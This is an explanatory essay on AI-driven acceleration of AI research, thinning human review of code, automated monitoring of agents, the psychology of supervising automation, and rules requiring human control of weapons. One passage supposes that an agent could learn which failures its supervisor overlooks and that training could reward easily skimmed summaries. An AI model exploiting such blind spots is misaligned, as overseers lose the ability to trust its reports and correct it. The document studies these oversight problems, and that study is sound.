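The failure matters more if AI progress relies heavily on this kind of research. Anthropic argues that progress needs little of it, since most advances come from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress depends on such research. Anthropic's argument is plausible for daily work, but somebody still has to decide what to enlarge and which results to trust.

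The company's evidence that Claude is learning to make such decisions is mixed. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that the models can help researchers who have gone wrong but would be poor replacements for researchers who are choosing well.

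### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

Even if coding gets faster and experiments get cheaper, the models might not improve any faster. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for faster AI progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

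METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had already criticised the evidence in an earlier risk report. Its May review found that a staff survey on the use of the models revealed little, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions (METR, 2026). People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic then invited METR to examine its internal data, and the researchers spent 11 weeks on it.

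METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On the company's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

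The researchers were confident that the company had not simply begun to add computing power faster. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that they attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this figure uncertain too. If it is right, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7, slightly less than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, though the margin of error is much wider than that shortfall.

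METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw in the summer, when people were working faster with AI's help but had not handed the work over to it.

The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves most readily, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Outsiders also have to take much of the analysis on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic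 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave a safety reason for keeping the causes of the speed-up secret, arguing that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster. He also called them commercially sensitive.

The August report's conclusion did not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the doubling threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had published an assessment of its newest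 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one describes a single model and the other describes the company's overall direction.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

The pace of progress can double and then hold steady, or it can keep rising as each improvement brings the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the second possibility self-sustaining acceleration and defines it as AI continuing to accelerate its own progress without any increase in human researchers or computing power. METR's finding does not meet this definition, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout.

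Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, efficiency rose 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Each gain affects the search for the next one in two ways. Directly, it may make further gains harder, since researchers find the easy ideas first. Indirectly, it makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself if

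a + b · c > 1

where each letter stands for a percentage response. When efficiency rises by 1%, the rate of discovery changes by a% through the direct route, and AI's capability rises by c%. When capability rises by 1%, the rate of discovery rises by b%.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.5, so the sum is 0.9. Discoveries come faster than before, but not fast enough to keep up with the growing total, so annual percentage growth shrinks. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. In ordinary industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect is well below 1, which is why companies must keep hiring more researchers to sustain the same growth.

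Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI would pass the threshold if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, well short of the fourfold gain from 15%. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

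The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, a kind of evidence that METR distrusts. It dates from September, before METR published its findings, and comes partly from METR, where the lead author, Cunningham, works. The estimate will be too high if engineers overestimate their gains. It is also an average over the whole period, so it will be below the current value if the return has been rising. Both errors are hard to quantify, so the 9% is better evidence that the threshold had not been far exceeded than that it is a long way off.

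Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop as it grows. Labs run experiments on large numbers of chips, and if AI proposes ten times as many experiments but the number of chips stays the same, most of those experiments will be delayed. Human judgement and good training data could also run short. The lunar factories that receive only 100 tonnes a year have the same problem, which is just as hard to see at first. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the study and was not confident in its conclusion.

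### Human review as the limit

People can read only so much code in a day. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The target was a number of pull requests, the bundles of changes that a developer submits for others to check. They reached it, but only in the tenth month:

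| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Total submissions tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. About half of all pull requests still got a person's approval without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but most of the added reviews were approvals without comment, which suggests that many reviewers kept up by looking less closely.

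The researchers attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same months, is a gain of 1.46 times, and they treat this company as an especially favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of the tools. They also found no sudden drop in quality, as developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But that measure misses undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain, so the harm from thinner review may appear only later.

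Public AI projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of code from 224 organisations, found that a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. This difference disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat its code. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the reviewed share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

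Anthropic has faced the same shortage of reviewers, and a copy of Claude now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can be accepted. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed these bugs, so this is a real gain, but the other two-thirds would still have passed. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may well share its blind spots, so its approval adds little independent evidence that the code is sound.

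The company's monitoring of its agents is also mostly automatic. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. A separate system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The software may well choose the right 50, but people depend on it to do so, much as Patriot crews depended on a computer to label what was on their screens.

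People can also create a delay on purpose. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next, and it postponed the start of one training run by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait gives its staff some time to examine a model before it influences its successor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check whether it keeps to the wait. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

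## What happens to the person who supervises

Engineers who automate a task usually keep somebody to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Patriot crews had this job, and so do developers who approve AI-written code. Psychologists have studied such work since the 1940s. Their best-known account of why it is difficult is a 1983 paper about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

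### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate as much as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to include the rare and difficult cases. The operator then has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

Taking over from the machine requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. But physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the machine may have become a beginner again. And because the machine hands over when something has gone wrong, the operator then needs more skill than usual.

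Operators also lose knowledge of the plant, because people learn how it behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but operators don't have that much time in an emergency.

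A machine can hide the first signs of trouble from the person supervising it. If a car's engine slowly loses power, for example, cruise control opens the throttle further and holds the speed at 100 km/h. The driver may notice nothing until the throttle is fully open and the car slows on a hill.

Bainbridge's argument ends with machines that make decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, since the company has already concluded that human judgement isn't good enough.

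This step is too strong, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. A passenger who could not plan the fastest route across a city can still see that a route crosses a closed bridge. The engineers who corrected Claude's route on Mars had ground-level pictures that the model had not seen. The argument is strongest when the supervisor has the same information as the machine but less ability and little time. Her other steps are claims about attention and skill that researchers can test.

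### Attention

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more signs of German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had volunteers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps but occasionally made a double jump. The hand made about 12 double jumps every half-hour, and most sessions lasted two hours, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*.

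Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press). In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, reproduces results from three laboratories. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two.

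Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's figures are less drastic, since even tired observers caught at least half of the signals. But those signals came every two or three minutes, whereas a real fault may come once a year. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

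Researchers still disagree about why detections fall. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or less willing to report a doubtful one. In many experiments false alarms fall along with detections, which suggests that people have learned how rare signals are and become more cautious. But people who look away or daydream would also have fewer detections and fewer false alarms, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

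Some remedies for the decline in vigilance work whatever its cause. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested something closer to supervising a machine. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation, keeping a target centred with a joystick and balancing fuel between tanks, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each 10-minute block contained 16 faults, and the volunteers had to catch any that the program missed. For half of the volunteers, the program missed the same number in every block, either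 two or seven. For the others, it alternated between missing two and missing seven.

Volunteers with the alternating program soon caught more than 80% of the faults that it missed. Those with the consistent program caught far fewer, and they still lagged after the researchers switched it off for the last 20 minutes. It made no clear difference whether the consistent program missed two faults or seven. People seem to relax when a machine performs predictably, even if it performs badly.

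The researchers had told the volunteers to concentrate on the other two tasks, so some of what looked like complacency was people following instructions. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that people caught the program's failures very efficiently when they had nothing else to do, whether or not its reliability varied. Giving supervisors other work may therefore harm their monitoring more than the machine's good record does. However, both experiments were short and do not show how well someone would watch a single reliable machine for months.

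### Trust

Inattention can explain why a supervisor misses a fault that the machine does not report. But automation bias also leads people to follow a machine's advice when a better instrument contradicts it.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with a program that reported events and recommended actions. They told the students that the gauges were always right but the program might not be. When the program failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the program recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

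Professionals made similar mistakes. In an earlier simulator study of 25 airline pilots by the same group, every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. They may have acted out of caution as much as bias, since an airliner can fly on its remaining engines and an engine fire can destroy it. But about two-thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared, so caution alone does not explain their decisions.

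In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person student crews were as likely as students working alone to miss events the automation hadn't reported and to follow its wrong advice. Training that specifically covered automation bias made students less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported events. However, a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

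### Skill

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and lost speed, and its wings stopped producing enough lift to hold it up. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

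Flight 447 fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The autopilot handled routine flying, then disconnected at night, in bad weather, with faulty instruments. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The aircraft's design made recovery harder. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to treat as valid, and sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

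But the accident is weaker evidence that automation had weakened the pilots' skill, because they may never have learned this particular skill. The investigators also reviewed 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost their speed readings, and none crashed. Most crews therefore coped with the handover, although some also failed to follow the correct procedure.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this directly by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who usually kept thinking about the flight while the computers flew it did better on these mental tasks. The results partly contradict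 Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to fade as well, but support her concern about knowledge.

The most widely discussed evidence from medicine is a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Four centres introduced an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still carried out some examinations without it. The researchers compared those unaided examinations before and after it arrived:

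| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is probably too large to be due to chance. But the researchers did not assign some doctors to work with AI and others without it, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. For example, the centres performed about 1,380 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired.

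Detection with the AI's help was also only about 25%, lower than the doctors had achieved alone before it arrived. Such systems usually raise detection, so this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed as well. And three months is a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised more than 2,000 times. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the machine to mark a growth, and they could probably break that habit more easily than regain a lost skill.

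Very short periods of automation seem to do no harm. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people perform simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, let a program do one of the tasks for ten minutes, and then return to working by hand. Over four rounds, they found no lasting drop in performance when people took over again. Nobody has established how much longer a machine can do the work before its supervisor's performance suffers.

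### People and machines deciding together

Even an attentive and skilled supervisor does not necessarily improve the result. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments measuring the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Wilson and colleagues cite the study to dispute the claim that having a person in the loop guarantees better performance.

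People and AI working together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, an AI system correctly identified fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, while people did little better than chance. Together they were right 69% of the time, apparently because people could not tell which of the system's judgements to reject.

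Combinations did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, before today's models, and many used volunteers who knew little about the subject. But in a trial with 50 doctors that Ethan Goh and colleagues published later in 2024, even doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Their median score on written cases was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it.

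These studies measure whether a person improves average accuracy. An organisation may instead employ a supervisor to prevent an occasional disaster, and accept slightly worse routine decisions as a result.

### When an override helps

A simple formula shows when supervision reduces errors. Suppose that a machine gets a share e of its outputs wrong. The supervisor catches and corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly changes a share f of the correct outputs. The error rate is then

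e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part represents errors that the supervisor misses, and the second represents errors that the supervisor introduces. If the supervisor catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs, the results are:

| Machine alone | With the supervisor | Supervision pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 0.4 false overrides |
| 5% | 4.4% | 0.8 false overrides |
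| 1% | 2.5% | 4 false overrides |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 40 false overrides |

A supervisor who corrects half of a machine's errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs cuts a 10% error rate to 6.8%, but raises a 1% rate to about 2.5%. At 1%, the machine makes so few errors that the supervisor adds more than they remove. Supervision increases errors when the machine's error rate is below f / (c + f), where c is the share of errors corrected and f is the share of correct outputs wrongly changed. Here that threshold is about 3.8%.

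Counting errors gives them all equal weight. Suppose instead that missing an error does 10 units of harm and wrongly overriding a correct output does 1. A machine with a 1% error rate makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, which do 100 units of harm. With the supervisor, the 5 remaining errors do 50 units, and about 20 false overrides add another 20. Supervision reduces the harm from 100 units to about 70, even though the number of wrong outputs rises from 10 to about 25.

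A false override may delay a rover parked on Mars by only a few hours, so a cautious supervisor is worth having there. When a Patriot crew faces a real missile, a false override could kill as many people as a missed error. The relative weight given to the two mistakes therefore has to depend on the task.

The formula also assumes that c and f stay the same as the machine improves, which is unlikely. Wolfe's experiment suggests that people miss more errors when errors are rare. Better machines also tend to eliminate obvious mistakes first, leaving those that people find hard to see. If the supervisor in the last example caught 20% of errors instead of 50%, the 8 remaining errors would cost 80 and the false overrides about 20, so the total would be back to 100. But a supervisor who intervenes less often may make fewer false overrides. If f also fell to 0.5%, the total would be 85, and supervision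 would still be worthwhile, not counting the supervisor's salary.

An organisation can estimate c by inserting known errors and f by having experts recheck the supervisor's changes. Without these figures, it can't tell whether the supervisor is reducing or increasing the number of errors.

### Supervising AI agents

The operators Bainbridge described could learn how the process they watched normally behaved. An AI agent may take a different sequence of actions each time, and it produces long records of its plans, messages and results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this makes the problem Bainbridge described worse. The person who has to check the work is often the one who wants it finished, so careful checking delays their own task. After repeated requests for permission, people stop reading what they approve, which the paper calls approval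 fatigue.

Some of the evidence for this comes from interviews with experienced developers, who sometimes relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Time pressure makes such shortcuts tempting. Participants in Faas and colleagues' grading exercise had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to judge and train their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful checking even less likely. An agent might also learn which failures its supervisor tends to overlook. The danger is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated the full loop in a deployed system.

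Their central claim, that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it, also goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Their position paper includes no new experiment, and many of the studies it cites concern people who use AI to write or make decisions, not people who supervise it for long periods. They consider the objection that users will adapt, as people did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts. That difference is real, but developers can make many actions reversible, which gives the supervisor a second chance to correct mistakes.

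Some evidence suggests that supervisors adapt. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let its coding agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from being in the loop, where they approved each step, to being on the loop, where they watched at least some of the time and interrupted when they chose to. The figures do not show whether their interruptions prevented more mistakes.

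### Supervisors who absorb the blame

A supervisor who can't prevent mistakes may still be held responsible for them. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Flight 447 was one of her examples, because early public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

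In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency among its drivers. Uber had earlier stopped putting a second person in each car. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

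Vasquez bore some responsibility, since watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had given one person a task that decades of research had shown people do badly, and a warning to stay alert would not have made it much easier. There is even less reason to blame a supervisor who had no way to know that anything was wrong, such as the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand.

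Wilson and colleagues quote the legal scholar Ben Green, who argues that requiring human oversight lets government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. An agency that can hold an employee responsible for an error has less reason to ask whether that employee could have caught it.

### Remedies, and which have been tested

Bainbridge's answer to failing attention was to have another machine keep watch and alert a person. The best test of this comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, in a trial of nearly 106,000 women whose main results appeared in 2025. Software scored each X-ray for risk. One radiologist read most of the images and two read the riskiest, whereas two normally read every image. Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under normal practice, and took 44% fewer readings. Radiologists therefore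 did better with the software, but the trial did not test the software alone, so it doesn't show whether they were needed.

Selecting cases this way fails if the software ranks a dangerous case as safe. Random audits can reveal such mistakes. Auditors who find no errors in 300 randomly chosen outputs can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, if they recognise every error. If they notice only half, the limit rises to 2%. Audits also give people time to think, and Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they were not under pressure. However, an audit usually comes too late to correct the decisions it examines.

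Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to check whether a supervisor is still alert. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to luggage X-rays, then telling the screener the weapon was not real. Vigilance experiments support the idea, since people who first practise with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when signals become rare. Bainbridge warned, however, that deliberately making a computer fail more often would destroy the operator's trust in it. Telling people promptly which errors were planted should reduce that risk.

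To preserve skill, Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Operators at one plant were already switching the process to manual on the night shift unless a manager was there to stop them. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues found that people who temporarily took over an automated task were better at spotting the automation's failures afterwards. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. But nobody has shown in a controlled trial that manual practice prevents accidents, and simulators can't reproduce faults their designers didn't foresee.

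Supervisors can also form their own opinion before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI system when measures of this kind forced them to think first. Participants disliked the measures that worked best, which gives companies that want satisfied users a reason to leave them out. The measures also take time, so they suit decisions like approving a loan better than urgent ones like stopping a missile.

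Better interfaces have a more limited effect. When Faas and colleagues let university tutors filter the AI conversations they reviewed, the tutors found the work more stimulating and valued being able to share cases with one another. But a better interface could not give their comments more influence over the assistant.

There is less evidence on giving supervisors real authority to stop a machine. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit personally from approving a machine's output, and that employers drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. In a related experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer errors of automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. These measures will help only if the supervisor has time to act. Bainbridge wrote that a process that can fail within seconds needs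 a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

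## Laws and rules that require human control

Lawmakers and armed forces have written rules that require people to do certain tasks, whether or not they do them well. These rules cover weapons, nuclear launches and civilian software, such as programs that rank job applicants. They are based on the idea that some decisions belong to people. One objection is that a machine should do any job it does better than a person, including killing.

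### The case for letting performance decide

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, began making this argument about weapons in the late 2000s. He pointed out that when soldiers break the laws of war, they often do so out of fear, anger, exhaustion or a wish for revenge, none of which affects a machine. If engineers can build a machine that breaks those laws less often than soldiers do in the same situation, he argued, using it would save innocent people, and an army would have to explain why it sent soldiers instead.

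There is good evidence for Arkin's claim about soldiers. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging property. Only 47% of the soldiers agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Arkin also cited the USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter. His best point is that a machine doesn't have to protect itself. A ship with nobody on board could have let the aircraft come much closer, because waiting too long would have put only the ship at risk.

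Arkin's claim about machines is a forecast. He accepted that no machine yet met his standard and supported a moratorium until one did. He expected the first uses to be narrow, such as searching buildings alongside soldiers. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed shot against coded rules and blocks any that breaks one. The Safety Cage on the InnoCube satellite works in a similar way, but it checks a speed of rotation, which a gyroscope can measure. Arkin's governor would have to check things that no sensor measures, such as whether a truck is carrying ammunition or refugees.

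In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the US government made the related claim that weapons with autonomous functions can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reported this, citing Newsweek. The claim is easier to defend than Arkin's because it compares one weapon with another. A missile that homes in on a tank endangers fewer bystanders than a barrage of unguided shells. But a person chose that tank, so the example supports automatic steering but is little evidence for letting software choose targets.

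### Evidence, accountability and dignity

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Attackers must also spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Software might learn to recognise a uniform but be unable to tell that the soldier wearing it is surrendering. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes these laws, raises this problem in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The committee finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

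Arkin could reply that soldiers misjudge these situations too, and that a machine with no fear of an ambush could wait longer for someone to surrender. That is possible, but nobody has the figures to settle it. The comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers used police reports and mileage, but armies don't publish how many attacks their soldiers make or how many are unlawful. If soldiers wrongly attacked someone in 1% of cases, a machine would need to make about 300 attacks without a mistake in similar conditions to show with reasonable confidence that it did better. An enemy who learned what the software looks for could then change the conditions.

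A lower error rate might not save lives overall if machines make more attacks. If soldiers make 1,000 attacks and 2% are wrong, they make 20 wrongful attacks. If cheap machines make 3,000 attacks and 1% are wrong, they make 30. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, made a similar point to NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, arguing that removing people from the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. The objection is sound, but it applies to any weapon that is cheap and safe to use, including drones that people fly by hand.

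Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots warned in a joint statement that autonomous weapons erode accountability (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The philosopher Robert Sparrow had set out the problem in 2007. A programmer can't foresee every attack, a commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. There may be no one to blame if the weapon does something that neither the programmer nor the commander could reasonably have expected.

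One reply is that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk, and that the state is responsible for what its forces do in any case. Accountability for human mistakes is also weaker than the objection suggests. Nobody was disciplined over the Vincennes, though the United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. Investigators could, however, question the captain and compare his answers with the ship's tapes, whereas they may be unable to reconstruct why a neural network picked a target. The objection is therefore a good reason to require records and weapons that people understand, but a weaker reason to require that a person decide when to fire.

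The argument from dignity holds that someone who decides to kill should at least be able to grasp what a human life is worth, and that software that matches a person to a pattern treats the victim as an object. This objection applies however well machines perform. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called letting fully autonomous weapons kill a "moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

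Critics reply that a gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider the individuals in it either, and that potential victims might care more about surviving than about who or what decides. This reply weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a human must make the decision. Such a person would reject Arkin's machine even if it made no mistakes. The argument for requiring a human decision also applies only to attacks on people, so it gives no reason to forbid Phalanx from shooting down a missile.

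### Tracking and tracing

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year the phrase was central to UN discussions, although governments did not agree on what it meant. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered a definition in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

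Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. For example, if a good reason not to attack arises, the machine should not attack. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the machine to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

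Suppose an officer identifies an enemy warship 60 kilometres away and fires a homing missile that flies at 300 metres a second. In the 200 seconds before it arrives, a ship moving at 15 metres a second, or about 30 knots, covers 3 kilometres. Two ships heading towards each other at that speed would close 6 kilometres, so if no other vessel is within that distance of the target, none can reach it before the missile does. The missile cannot apply the laws of war, but it largely satisfies tracking, because the facts that justified the attack will probably still be true on impact. Tracing is easy, since the officer chose the ship and understands the weapon.

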